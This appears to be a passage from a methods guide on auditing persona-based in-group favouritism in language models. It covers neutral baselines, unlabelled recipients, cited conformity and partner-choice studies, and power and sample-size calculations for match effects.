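The split also depends on how people treat a blank. A grader who sees no name may judge the answer on its own, or may wonder who wrote it. Feld and his co-authors worked out what happens in the second case. Let e be the true in-group gain, x the true out-group loss, and p the probability that the unlabelled person belongs to the grader's own group. A grader who guesses according to the odds adds p × e to the nameless exam's score and takes off (1 − p) × x. The measured effects then become

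measured in-group gain = (1 − p) × (e + x)

measured out-group loss = p × (e + x)

The two still add up to e + x, so the match effect is unchanged. But the split between them now depends only on p, and so provides no evidence about whether the grader favours one group or penalises the other.

A language model's assumptions about unlabelled recipients could make identical biases look different. Suppose a model's personas never favour their own religion and always take 10 points from the other, and the model assumes that an unlabelled person is Christian with a probability of 90%. Measured against the unlabelled recipient, its Christian persona will show an in-group gain of 1 and an out-group loss of 9, while its Muslim persona will show a gain of 9 and a loss of 1. A researcher might report that Christians penalise outsiders while Muslims reward their own, when the results differ only because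 the model assumes that most unlabelled people are Christian. Averaging over the two personas would give a gain of 5 and a loss of 5, which is also wrong, because the true values are 0 and 10.

Fershtman and his colleagues saw this problem in Israel, where about 9% of the Jewish population is ultra-orthodox and an anonymous player is probably secular. So they told another group of senders that the other player had a 50% chance of being ultra-orthodox. These senders gave 99.6 shekels on average, close to the 94.1 that secular players received, and Fershtman and his colleagues concluded that the favouritism was genuine nepotism.

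This is weaker support than it seems, because the experiment was too small to distinguish senders who ignored the odds from senders who followed them. Senders who guessed by the odds would have given the average of 133.2 and 94.1, or about 114 shekels. The actual figure is 14 shekels lower, but the paper's significance tests imply a standard error of about 16 for that difference.

The exam data give a somewhat sharper test. If graders guess by the odds, there should be an out-group loss wherever there is an in-group gain, in the ratio of p to 1 − p. There was no loss, so the prediction fits badly, with p-values of 0.053 for nationality and 0.027 for gender. Feld and colleagues also considered the case where only some graders guess by the odds. They calculated that the in-group gain for nationality would stay statistically significant unless more than half of graders did so.

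People may also assume that an unlabelled person is like themselves. If Flemish students assumed an anonymous Belgian was Flemish and Walloon students assumed he was Walloon, p would be 1 for both groups. The whole match effect would then look like an out-group loss, as it did in Belgium. Fershtman and his co-authors raise this possibility in their conclusion. Comparing the two personas can reveal a shared assumption that the recipient belongs to the majority, because that assumption shifts their results in opposite directions, but it can't reveal that each persona assumes the recipient is like itself. To detect that, the researcher has to ask each persona, in a separate copy of the conversation, what it assumes about the unlabelled recipient.

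### Conformity to AI and human peers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used a neutral baseline to measure whether models conform more to their own group. They tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions, where each question had one right answer. A model first answered alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a new conversation, after seven scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. Conformity is the share of these trials in which the model switched to that answer.

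The system prompt assigned the model to a group, and each participant's answer carried a group label. The groups were either Blue and Green, which were arbitrary, AI assistants and human participants, or the model's own family and GPT models. In the baseline, neither the model nor the participants had a group, and conformity was 13.3%. The table gives the results in percent, with the gain and loss in percentage points.

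| Groups | In-group majority | Out-group majority | In-group gain | Out-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

On average, models conformed more to their own group than to unlabelled participants, and less to the other group. Both average differences are statistically significant, but the out-group decrease for humans and the in-group increase for model families are not. The experiment is modelled on a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed 32% of the time without groups, 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group majority. The effects in models have the same direction but are far smaller.

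Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved baseline conformity to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority, and neither differs significantly from the baseline. The gap between the two fell from about 9 points to about 2.5. It also shrank relative to the baseline, so the reasoning did more than reduce conformity overall. A small effect probably remains, since the in-group increase and the out-group decrease were both still significant for Blue and Green.

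People who face a wrong majority usually conform less when one other participant gives the right answer. But in Soffer and her co-authors' experiment, replacing one of the seven with a correct participant from the majority's own group changed little. When the correct participant came from the other group, conformity to an in-group majority rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, and conformity to an out-group majority fell from 7.6% to 5.2%. Seeing both labels side by side may have made the division between the groups more prominent. With step-by-step reasoning, a correct participant from the other group no longer raised conformity to an in-group majority.

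The split into gain and loss is less certain than it looks in the table, because the baseline removes both labels at once. Moving from the baseline to an in-group majority gives the model a group, labels the participants and makes the two match, and any of these could change the answer. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, became less conformist with every kind of label, including its own group's. If labels of any kind lowered conformity by 3 points across all the models, the right baseline would be 10.3%. The in-group gain would then be 6.4 points and the out-group loss 2.7, so the gain would be larger than the loss, the reverse of the table. Running a labelled model with unlabelled participants, and an unlabelled model with labelled ones, would show how much each label contributes.

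The 9-point difference between the in-group and out-group majorities does not have this problem, since both majorities are labelled. For Blue and Green, it also doesn't reflect a preference for one colour. Most trials put the model in Group Blue, but Soffer and colleagues got nearly identical results when they swapped the colours.

They did not swap AI and human in this way. To avoid role-play, they kept every model's real identity as an AI, so AI was always the in-group and humans the out-group. The 5.6-point difference may come from siding with one's own kind, or from a belief that AI systems are more reliable on exam questions, which a model might hold even when playing a human. Showing the same two majorities to a model told that it is a human participant would distinguish these explanations. The comparison of model families has the same problem, since GPT was always the out-group.

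One of their further experiments shows how useful a neutral persona is. They labelled the participants as safety-aligned or unaligned systems, or as audited or unaudited agents. They told the model that it had the credential, told it that it lacked the credential, or didn't mention its standing. When they didn't mention it, conformity was 19.6% for a majority with the credential and 6.2% for one without. This 13.4-point difference is a general preference for the credential, because the model had no standing for the participants to match. Matching mattered less, since a model without the credential conformed more to others without it than a model with the credential did, but no more than in the unlabelled baseline.

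### Choosing a partner

A neutral persona can also reverse what a result seems to mean. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent prefers partners with its own personality. The agent, called the host, read a task and chose one of six candidates. Five were each described as high on one of the standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the sixth was balanced. The prompt stated that all six ran on the same model with the same abilities. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the candidates' order and names were random.

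Wang and her co-authors first checked that the descriptions worked. Each personality answered a short questionnaire five times in character, and scored higher on its own trait than the others did. Each also wrote replies to two workplace situations. A different model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated these replies without being told which personality had written them, and scored each personality higher on its trait than it scored the balanced one.

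| Trait | Questionnaire (1–5): with the trait | Other personalities | Blind rating (1–7): with the trait | Balanced personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.80 | 3.24 | 5.83 | 4.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.00 | 4.34 | 6.50 | 5.67 |
| Extraversion | 5.00 | 3.02 | 6.50 | 4.00 |
| Agreeableness | 4.40 | 3.50 | 7.00 | 5.33 |
| Neuroticism | 4.80 | 2.24 | 5.67 | 2.00 |

Hosts chose a candidate of their own type in 25 of 225 trials (11.1%), with 45 trials for each of the five personalities. Random choice among the six candidates would give 16.7%. Wang and her co-authors report that the hosts' rate was significantly lower than this and conclude that hosts seek partners who complement them.

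Even without a personality, though, hosts do not choose at random. In 150 trials with a neutral host, the conscientious candidate won 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. The other three never won. Neutral hosts always chose the open candidate for creative work and nearly always the conscientious one for planning and problem-solving. For analysis, they chose the neurotic candidate 36.7% of the time, usually because it would notice flaws quickly. They treated personality as a skill, although the prompt described the candidates' abilities as identical.

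This task fit is a rival explanation for almost any choice in the experiment. A conscientious host may pick a conscientious planner because the two are similar, or because hosts in general favor conscientious planners. The neutral hosts show how often task fit alone would produce a match. If the host's personality had no effect on the choice, conscientious hosts would choose their own type 68.7% of the time, open hosts 22.0%, neurotic hosts 9.3%, and extraverted and agreeable hosts never. These rates average 20%, or 45 of the 225 trials. This is a better benchmark than one in six, and it increases the shortfall from 12.5 trials to 20.

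The shortfall comes almost entirely from one personality.

| Host's personality | Own type chosen, of 45 | Expected from neutral hosts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 13 (28.9%) | 30.9 (68.7%) | −17.9 |
| Open | 11 (24.4%) | 9.9 (22.0%) | +1.1 |
| Neurotic | 1 (2.2%) | 4.2 (9.3%) | −3.2 |
| Extraverted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conscientious hosts account for about 18 of the 20 missing matches. Open hosts behaved like neutral ones. Extraverted and agreeable hosts showed no attraction to their own type, but they could not have shown avoidance either, because neutral hosts never chose those candidates. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general preference for similar partners in this model, but its evidence for a preference for dissimilar partners comes mainly from the conscientious hosts.

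Even those hosts may not have chosen partners for being different from them. They most often chose the neurotic candidate (35.6%), whose description included "double-checks work frequently". In the manipulation check, the blind judge gave the neurotic personality 6.67 for conscientiousness, slightly more than the conscientious one, so a host that picked it may have chosen it for being as careful as itself. The hosts typically said that a vigilant or inventive partner would cover what they lacked. This supports the view that they were choosing for difference, but a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what determined its choice.

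A fairer comparison would be between the conscientious hosts and hosts with the other four personalities, rather than the neutral host. Having any personality might make a host less likely to choose the conscientious candidate. The match effect accounts for this because it includes only hosts with personalities, and Wang and colleagues have the data to calculate it.

However, a forced choice cannot separate an in-group gain from an out-group loss, because choosing one candidate more often means choosing others less often. The balanced candidate might have served as a neutral recipient, but hosts chose it only once in 375 trials. Rating each candidate separately would avoid both problems.

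### Why the blank is not empty

A model without an assigned persona still has the identity its developer trained into it, that of an AI assistant, usually a helpful and careful one. Wang and her co-authors found traces of this in their questionnaires, where every personality's self-description was fairly conscientious, including those whose assigned description did not mention this trait. Soffer's models were also AI systems in the baseline, though the prompt did not mention it.

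The neutral persona may therefore share an attribute with some of the recipients. The neutral hosts' liking for conscientious partners could be a preference for similar partners. That is unlikely here, because hosts that the prompt made conscientious chose such partners less often, and because neutral hosts never chose them for creative work. But in a study of AI and human recipients, leaving out the persona gives a weaker form of the AI persona, so that row is not neutral.

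Unlabelled recipients pose the same difficulty. Soffer and her co-authors suggest that models may assume unlabelled participants are human. If so, the baseline for the AI and human groups is a second out-group cell. The formula for guessing then predicts an in-group gain and no out-group loss, which is close to what they found. They also suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human majorities from the discount. To distinguish the two explanations, the prompt could say that participants are equally likely to be human or AI, as the Israeli senders were told about ultra-orthodox and secular players. If the first explanation is right, conformity should then rise above the level for human participants.

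Removing a label can also remove information that has nothing to do with the group. In the rent example, a man who mentions his church also shows that he belongs to a community and perhaps that he is reliable, and deleting the sentence removes that information too. Replacing the church with a football club keeps the request the same length and still shows that he belongs to a community. A blank can also look like an omission. Four of the 33 graders who answered Feld's survey said they had felt annoyed with students who left out their names. Excluding them did not reduce the in-group gain, but a model given a religion field marked "not stated" might well treat the applicant less favourably.

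No single baseline recipient is certain to be neutral, so researchers can use several, such as a request with no group detail, one with an unrelated detail, and one from a group outside the grid. They can also vary the neutral persona, for example by using an empty system prompt and "You are a keen gardener". If the in-group gain stays at about 6 points across all these baselines, it probably does not depend on what the model infers from any one of them. If the gain ranges from 1 to 9 points, researchers can still report the match effect, because the baseline score cancels out of it, but they cannot reliably say whether the model favours one group or penalises the other.

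## How many trials and scenarios the test needs

In a small experiment, a model that favours its persona's group by 3 points may show a match effect of 0 or 6 points, because its answers vary from trial to trial and from scenario to scenario. A researcher can work out in advance how large the experiment has to be. This depends on the size and shape of the favouritism, and on how many different scenarios, names and persona wordings the trials include.

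### The standard error of the match effect

If a researcher repeated an experiment many times, the estimates would scatter around the true value. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error. Suppose each cell of a two-by-two grid has n independent trials, and the answers within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The average of one cell then has a variance of σ²/n. The match effect combines the four averages with equal weights:

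match effect = ½ (A to A) + ½ (B to B) − ½ (A to B) − ½ (B to A)

Halving an average divides its variance by four, and the variances of independent averages add up even when the formula subtracts one average from another. So

variance = 4 × ¼ × σ²/n = σ²/n

standard error = σ/√n

The main effect of the recipient combines the same four averages, with weights of the same size but different signs, so it has the same standard error. A match effect of 5 points is therefore as easy to detect as a main effect of 5 points.

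In the usual two-sided 5% test, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because only one estimate in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth. Setting the match effect equal to 2.8σ/√n and solving for n gives

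trials per cell = 7.85 × σ² / (match effect)²

Wegner and Crano, for example, had 36 students in each of the four cells that paired Black or white students with Black or white experimenters. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which averaged about 0.45 across their cells. Their standard error was therefore about 7.5 percentage points, and their match effect of 29 points was almost four standard errors from zero. If the true effect had been less than 21 points, their power would have been below 80%.

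### The rule of sixteen

Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, compares an interaction with a main effect twice its size. Suppose a model gives recipient A 25 points more than recipient B under persona A, and 15 points more under persona B. The main effect of the recipient is 20 and the difference in differences is 10. With N trials in total, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the main effect and 4σ/√N for the difference in differences. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Matching the power of the main effect therefore takes 4² = 16 times the sample.

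The match effect is half the difference in differences, or 5 points. It has the same standard error as the main effect but is a quarter of the size, so detecting it again takes 16 times the sample.

One reader of Gelman's post correctly objected that halving the contrast in this way removes the extra standard error, so the rule only reflects the fact that smaller effects need larger samples. The rule depends on an assumption about how large interactions usually are, which Gelman accepts may not hold. In a follow-up post (2023), he shows that the interaction needs 4 times the main effect's sample if the two gaps are 30 and 10, but the same sample if they are 40 and 0.

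In all of these examples, the model prefers group A under one or both personas. If each persona favours its own group by the same amount, the rule of sixteen doesn't apply because there is no main effect to compare the interaction with.

### Three patterns with the same gap

The following table applies the formula to three models. In all three, persona A favours its own group by 0.3 standard deviations, and the models differ only in how persona B scores the two recipients. Each persona's gap is its score for recipient A minus its score for recipient B, and the match effect is half the difference between the two personas' gaps.

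| Pattern | Gap under persona A | Gap under persona B | Match effect | Trials per cell | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each persona favours its own group | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 88 | 352 |
| Only persona A favours its own group | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 349 | 1,396 |
| Both favour group A, persona B half as strongly | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 1,396 | 5,584 |

The number of trials needed per cell is 7.85 divided by the square of the match effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. Rounded up, match effects of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 require 88, 349 and 1,396 trials per cell.

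An auditor who tested only persona A would need about 350 trials, 175 for each recipient, to detect the gap of 0.3. Adding the second persona requires no extra trials if each persona favours its own group, since the same 350 can be spread over four cells. If only one persona favours its own group, the test needs four times as many trials. Testing whether an effect disappears under a second condition takes twice as many observations per cell as finding the effect in the first place, a rule that Simonsohn (2014) checked by simulation in *RCode validating 2n rule*. There are also twice as many cells, so the total is four times as large. With only 175 trials per cell, the auditor would have just 51% power to detect the one-sided pattern.

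A researcher rarely knows the pattern beforehand, so it is safer to plan for one-sided favouritism. Underpowered studies also overestimate the effects they detect. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half its size, and that the few interactions that reach significance are estimated, on average, at more than three times their true size. A published match effect from a small grid is therefore a poor guide to how large the effect will be in the next study.

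With k groups, the match effect compares k matched cells with k(k − 1) mismatched ones, and its variance is σ²/(n(k − 1)). Detecting a match effect of 0.3 with five religions requires 22 trials in each of the 25 cells, or 550 in total. A researcher who wants to know whether hostility between two particular religions explains the result has to test all ten pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated six such comparisons among four identical models. Without correction, at least one comparison was falsely significant in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. With ten pairs, the corrected threshold is 0.5%, and detecting an effect of 0.3 in any one pair requires 148 trials per cell, or 3,700 in total.

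### Why more samples from one prompt are not enough

These numbers assume independent trials. Sending the same four prompts 349 times would produce 349 answers per cell, but the result would describe only one story. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, lists this problem among its threats to valid conclusions and gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 answers from one model as though they came from 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

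A model's repeated answers to the same item can be almost identical. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), two answers from Qwen3-8B to the same item correlated at 0.97, so together they gave as much information about the average score as 1.015 independent answers. At that correlation, a hundred answers would give as much information as 1.03 independent answers. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that each of three small open-weight models gave effectively the same rating whenever it received the same prompt.

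These correlations somewhat overstate the problem for a crossed design. Answers to the same story resemble each other partly because some stories get higher scores than others, and that difference cancels when every combination of persona and recipient uses the same stories. Variation in favouritism from story to story does not cancel. For example, a model might favour its persona's group strongly when the request is for rent and not at all when it is for a bicycle.

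Let τ be the standard deviation of the match effect across scenarios, and let σ now be the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose the researcher uses m scenarios and draws r answers per cell in each. The match effect measured in one scenario differs from the overall average for two reasons. The scenario has its own true match effect, which adds a variance of τ², and the answers are noisy, which adds σ²/r. Averaging over m scenarios divides both by m:

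variance = τ²/m + σ²/(mr)

More answers shrink only the second term. With τ = 0.3 and a true match effect of 0.1, 80% power requires 0.1 to be 2.8 standard errors, so even with unlimited answers

scenarios needed = 7.85 × 0.3² / 0.1² = 70.7

or 71. The researcher also has to estimate τ from the same scenarios, which adds about two more. With σ = 1, the trade-off looks like this.

| Answers per cell in each scenario | Scenarios needed | Calls to the model |
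|---|---|---|
| 1 | 856 | 3,424 |
| 10 | 150 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 79 | 31,600 |
| Unlimited | 71 | Unlimited |

Collecting one answer per cell takes the fewest calls, but someone has to write and check 856 scenarios. If a scenario costs C and a call costs c, the total cost is lowest with (σ/τ) × √(C/4c) answers per cell. At $1 per scenario and one cent per call, that is about 17 answers per cell, which takes 117 scenarios and costs $197. One answer per cell would cost $890, and 100 would cost $395.

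With only 20 scenarios, power in this example cannot exceed about 32%, however many answers the model gives. Ignoring the variation between scenarios would also make the standard error too small. With 100 answers per cell in each scenario, the correct standard error is √(0.0045 + 0.0005) = 0.071, but treating the 2,000 answers per cell as independent gives 0.022. A nominal 5% test using the smaller figure would find a significant match effect more than half the time even if the true average effect were zero.

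Even formal power calculations sometimes count repeated runs of the same task as independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of programs edited by language models, planned for 72 pairs of results per model by running each of 36 tasks twice. It acknowledges that the planned power no longer applied once the task became the unit of analysis. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' 225 partner choices came from 15 shared tasks. Chen, by contrast, counted whole societies of agents rather than individual calls.

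How much repetition helps depends on how large σ²/r is compared with τ². *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula of the same form for comparing two models' accuracy. In one invented example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and further repetition could not lower it below 6.6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of variation on real tests and found that variation between repeated answers is usually larger than variation between questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, variation between questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error. Repetition is therefore worthwhile on many tests of accuracy, but all of Wang's data come from questions with right answers, and it is unclear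 whether favouritism varies as little from story to story.

Some researchers remove the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the model will run at that setting, because it can change the effect being measured. Suppose a model chooses the recipient from its persona's group 55% of the time in every scenario. At temperature zero, it would always give its most likely answer, so the 55% would become 100%. If the model answers with a single word or number, Miller recommends reading the probability of each possible answer directly. This removes σ without changing the model's behaviour, though the variation between scenarios remains.

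### Names, persona wordings and models

Researchers sample names as well as scenarios. "Muhammad" and "Yusuf" both suggest a Muslim recipient, and a conclusion about Muslim recipients should hold for names that the experiment did not use. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) make this argument about psychologists who show participants faces from two ethnic groups and want their conclusions to apply to other faces and other participants. Repeating an audit with the same names is therefore a weak replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli, and often more of them.

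A full crossing cancels each name's general popularity. What remains is how much more a particular name gains from its own group's persona than other names do. Let η be the standard deviation of that gain across names, and q the number of names per group. The match effect averages the gains of the two groups, so names add a variance of η²/(2q). Persona wordings work the same way. If the favouritism varies between wordings with a standard deviation of κ, then w wordings per group add κ²/(2w). The whole variance is

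τ²/m + η²/(2q) + κ²/(2w) + σ²/(trials per cell)

To shrink a term, the researcher has to add more of the thing it describes. The next table assumes 100 scenarios, τ = 0.3, η = κ = 0.2 and σ = 1. All four cells of a scenario use the same pair of names and the same pair of persona wordings, and the researcher rotates the pairs across scenarios.

| Names per group | Wordings per group | Answers per cell in each scenario | Calls | Smallest match effect with 80% power |
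|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 400 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 400 | 0.30 |

Spreading the original 400 calls over more names and wordings helps more than making ten times as many calls. With only one wording per group, the researcher also can't estimate from the data how much the wording matters, and would report a standard error that leaves it out. The design in the last row is also easier to analyze. Since every scenario has its own names and wordings, all the variation appears between scenarios, and an ordinary t-test on the 100 scenario-level match effects accounts for it.

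Published audits often use many calls but few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how models evaluate company founders, with 5,400 calls per model run. It used only three female and three male names for each of six origin groups, which the paper lists as a limitation. The number of names matters more when estimating a general preference between two groups, because the popularity of each name no longer cancels out. If the popularity of names has a standard deviation of 0.2, using six names per group leaves a standard error of at least 0.12 (0.2 × √(2/6)).

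Names sometimes matter very little. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 40 name pairs, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The standard deviation between pairs was only 0.004 times the spread of scores, and leaving out any one pair changed the main results by at most 0.02. But the study had no personas, so it measured the general popularity of names and does not show that a Black persona and a white persona would respond to all Black names alike.

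Biographies are sampled materials too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave a model up to 2,700 biographies and had it answer up to 116 survey questions with each one. When the analysis accounted for the repeated use of both questions and biographies, the large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not.

Models belong in the formula only if the claim is about language models in general. If an auditor wants to know about five particular models, those five are the whole population and add no variance. For a general claim, if the match effect varies between models with a standard deviation of λ, K models add λ²/K to the variance. With λ = 0.2 and five models, the standard error is at least 0.09, and the t-test has only four degrees of freedom. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results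 from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive. Standard methods for clustered data also understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, these methods need about 50 clusters, and with panels of 11 to 20 models a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Models from the same company or trained on similar data are not independent draws, so a dozen of them may provide less information than a dozen independent models.

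### What a pilot has to measure

To use the formula, a researcher needs some idea of τ, η, κ and σ. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends running a small pilot that crosses everything likely to vary, then calculating which additions would reduce the error most. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model caused most of the variance. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would have cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. On a test of general knowledge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. Neither result shows where the variance lies in a study of favouritism, so each new design needs its own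 pilot.

The pilot has to repeat each prompt, even if the main study will not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a study with one run per prompt cannot compute its own noise floor. The variance of the match effects across scenarios estimates τ² + σ²/r, so to estimate τ², the researcher measures σ from the repeated answers and subtracts σ²/r from that variance.

Suppose a pilot has 30 scenarios and 5 answers per cell, with σ = 1, and the scenario-level match effects have a variance of 0.29. Subtracting the sampling variance of 1/5 leaves τ² = 0.09, or τ = 0.3. But a variance estimated from 30 scenarios has a standard error of about 26%, which is 0.076 here. One standard error in either direction gives a τ between 0.12 and 0.41. Over that range, detecting an effect of 0.1 would take between about 11 and 130 scenarios, even with unlimited answers. With 50 answers per cell, the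 expected variance is 0.11 and the range for τ narrows to between 0.25 and 0.35. Collecting many answers per prompt therefore helps in a pilot, and the main study should have enough scenarios for a τ near the top of the range.

### Planning for a null result

A match effect that is not significant may still be large. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models treat Black applicants better when they rate applications one at a time than when they rank them side by side, as an earlier audit of charitable aid had suggested. In hiring, this interaction between format and race was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The interval includes a reversal as large as the one in the earlier audit, so Vohra and Ravikiran did not base their conclusion on this estimate.

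To support a claim that favouritism is negligible, a researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, the smallest match effect that would matter. An equivalence test then asks whether the data rule out effects as large as Δ in either direction. It consists of two one-sided 5% tests, one against +Δ and one against −Δ. Both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires Δ to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors, and so

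trials per cell = 8.56 × σ² / Δ²

This is 9% more than the sample needed to detect an effect of size Δ. In the earlier example with τ = 0.3, ruling out a match effect of 0.1 requires at least 78 scenarios instead of 71.

The margin should be based on the consequences of the decision. Suppose a charity approves 30% of requests, and its auditor thinks a 5-point gap in approval rates between in-group and out-group applicants would be unacceptable. With independent requests, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the study needs 8.56 × 0.21/0.05² = 720 requests per cell, or 2,880 in total. A 3-point margin requires almost 8,000 requests in total. These sample sizes are based on a true effect of zero. If the true effect is half the margin, the same study has about 42% power, and restoring power to 80% requires nearly three times as many trials.

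An auditor can also take the margin from earlier results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the gap between its two tiers of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. Vohra and Ravikiran used the disparities published in the earlier audit as their margins. For hiring ratings, their data ruled out a difference above 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, but 150 sets of four applications could only rule out penalties above 0.174. Adding 600 sets lowered that bound to 0.052. They disclosed that they added these sets after seeing the first estimate, which is reasonable, but a power calculation would have shown beforehand that 150 were too few. They added no sets in lending and triage, so a penalty of the published size remains possible there.

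Some researchers don't choose a margin in advance and instead report the smallest one that their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this so that the margin doesn't depend on the researchers' judgment. With its 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect could be statistically significant, so a test against zero would reveal little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes the opposing view that such a figure is only an exclusion bound, which shows which effects the data rule out but not that the remaining ones are too small to matter. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody describes the bound as proof of equal treatment. An auditor who has to decide whether a system is acceptable still needs a margin, and choosing it after seeing the bound makes it too easy for the system to pass.

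### Simulating the experiment before running it

The formulas assume that every cell has the same number of trials and that scores can take any value. Real experiments have ratings from 1 to 10, refusals and unbalanced schedules, all of which simulation can handle. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes the basic method, which is to generate random data many times, fit the model each time, and count how often the result is significant. A researcher can apply this method to a grid of personas and recipients as follows.

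1. Write out the planned schedule, with one row per call giving the scenario, persona, persona wording, recipient, name and repetition.
2. Choose the four cell means for the pattern under test, including any main effects. For one-sided favouritism these might be 6.3 and 6.0 under persona A, and 6.0 and 6.0 under persona B.
3. Draw random values for the materials. Each scenario i gets a general level s and a match deviation u, with standard deviation τ. Each name j gets a popularity v and a deviation h, with standard deviation η. Each wording l gets a generosity a and a deviation k, with standard deviation κ.
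4. Generate the score in each row. Let c be +1 if persona and recipient match and −1 if they do not, and let e be random noise with standard deviation σ. Then score = cell mean + s + v + a + (c/2) × (u + h + k) + e.
5. Round the scores to the scale, cut them off at its ends, and delete rows at the refusal rate seen in the pilot.
6. Run the exact analysis planned for the real data, and record the estimate, the p-value and the 90% confidence interval.
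7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at least 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to about one percentage point either way.
8. Set the match effect to zero, keep the main effects, and repeat. About 5% of the results should be significant, and the share of 90% intervals inside the margin is the power of the equivalence test.

Because of the factor of ½ in step 4, a deviation of u raises the matched cells by u/2 and lowers the mismatched cells by u/2, so the scenario's match effect changes by u. To check the program, a researcher can set η and κ to zero, leave out the rounding and refusals, and use 150 scenarios with 10 answers per cell, τ = 0.3, σ = 1 and a match effect of 0.1. The power should be near 80%.

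Step 8 is as important as the power calculation because it tests the analysis. If 30% of simulations without a match effect show a significant one, the analysis is probably treating repeated answers as independent, or the schedule is mixing a main effect into the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran had the second problem in a side experiment on the wording of instructions, where their schedule gave each application only some of the names. As a result, the applications with Black names had already averaged lower under the original instructions than those with white names (2.96 against 3.39), and this difference looked like an effect of race under the new instructions. A simulation with that schedule, applications of varying quality and no racial bias would have produced the same false effect.

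It would also have caught an error that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had compared the range of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, obtained a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so most of that ratio would have appeared without any bias. The same error would make the largest gap in a grid of five religions look large compared with the noise in a single cell.

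After collecting the real data, a researcher can run a similar check by adding a known effect to them. For example, adding half a point to a random half of the matched answers should raise the match effect by a quarter of a point. When Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 positions to their rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48 and 0.19. For added disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, it recovered 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals included zero. The analysis could therefore reliably detect the larger disparities, but not ones as small as the 0.067 positions in dispute.

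## Fitting the model and ruling out effects of the scale

A regression estimates the match effect from individual answers and can allow it to differ between scenarios. For persona i, recipient j and scenario k, the equation is

score = g + p_i + r_j + m × M + s_k + u_k × M + e

where M is +½ if persona and recipient match and −½ if they do not.

- g, p_i and r_j are the grand mean, the persona effect and the recipient effect, as in the four-part sum for a cell mean.
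- m is the match effect.
- s_k is the scenario's varying intercept, which raises or lowers all its scores.
- u_k is the scenario's match slope. The match effect in scenario k is m + u_k, and the standard deviation of u_k is the τ of the power calculations.
- e is the noise in a single answer.

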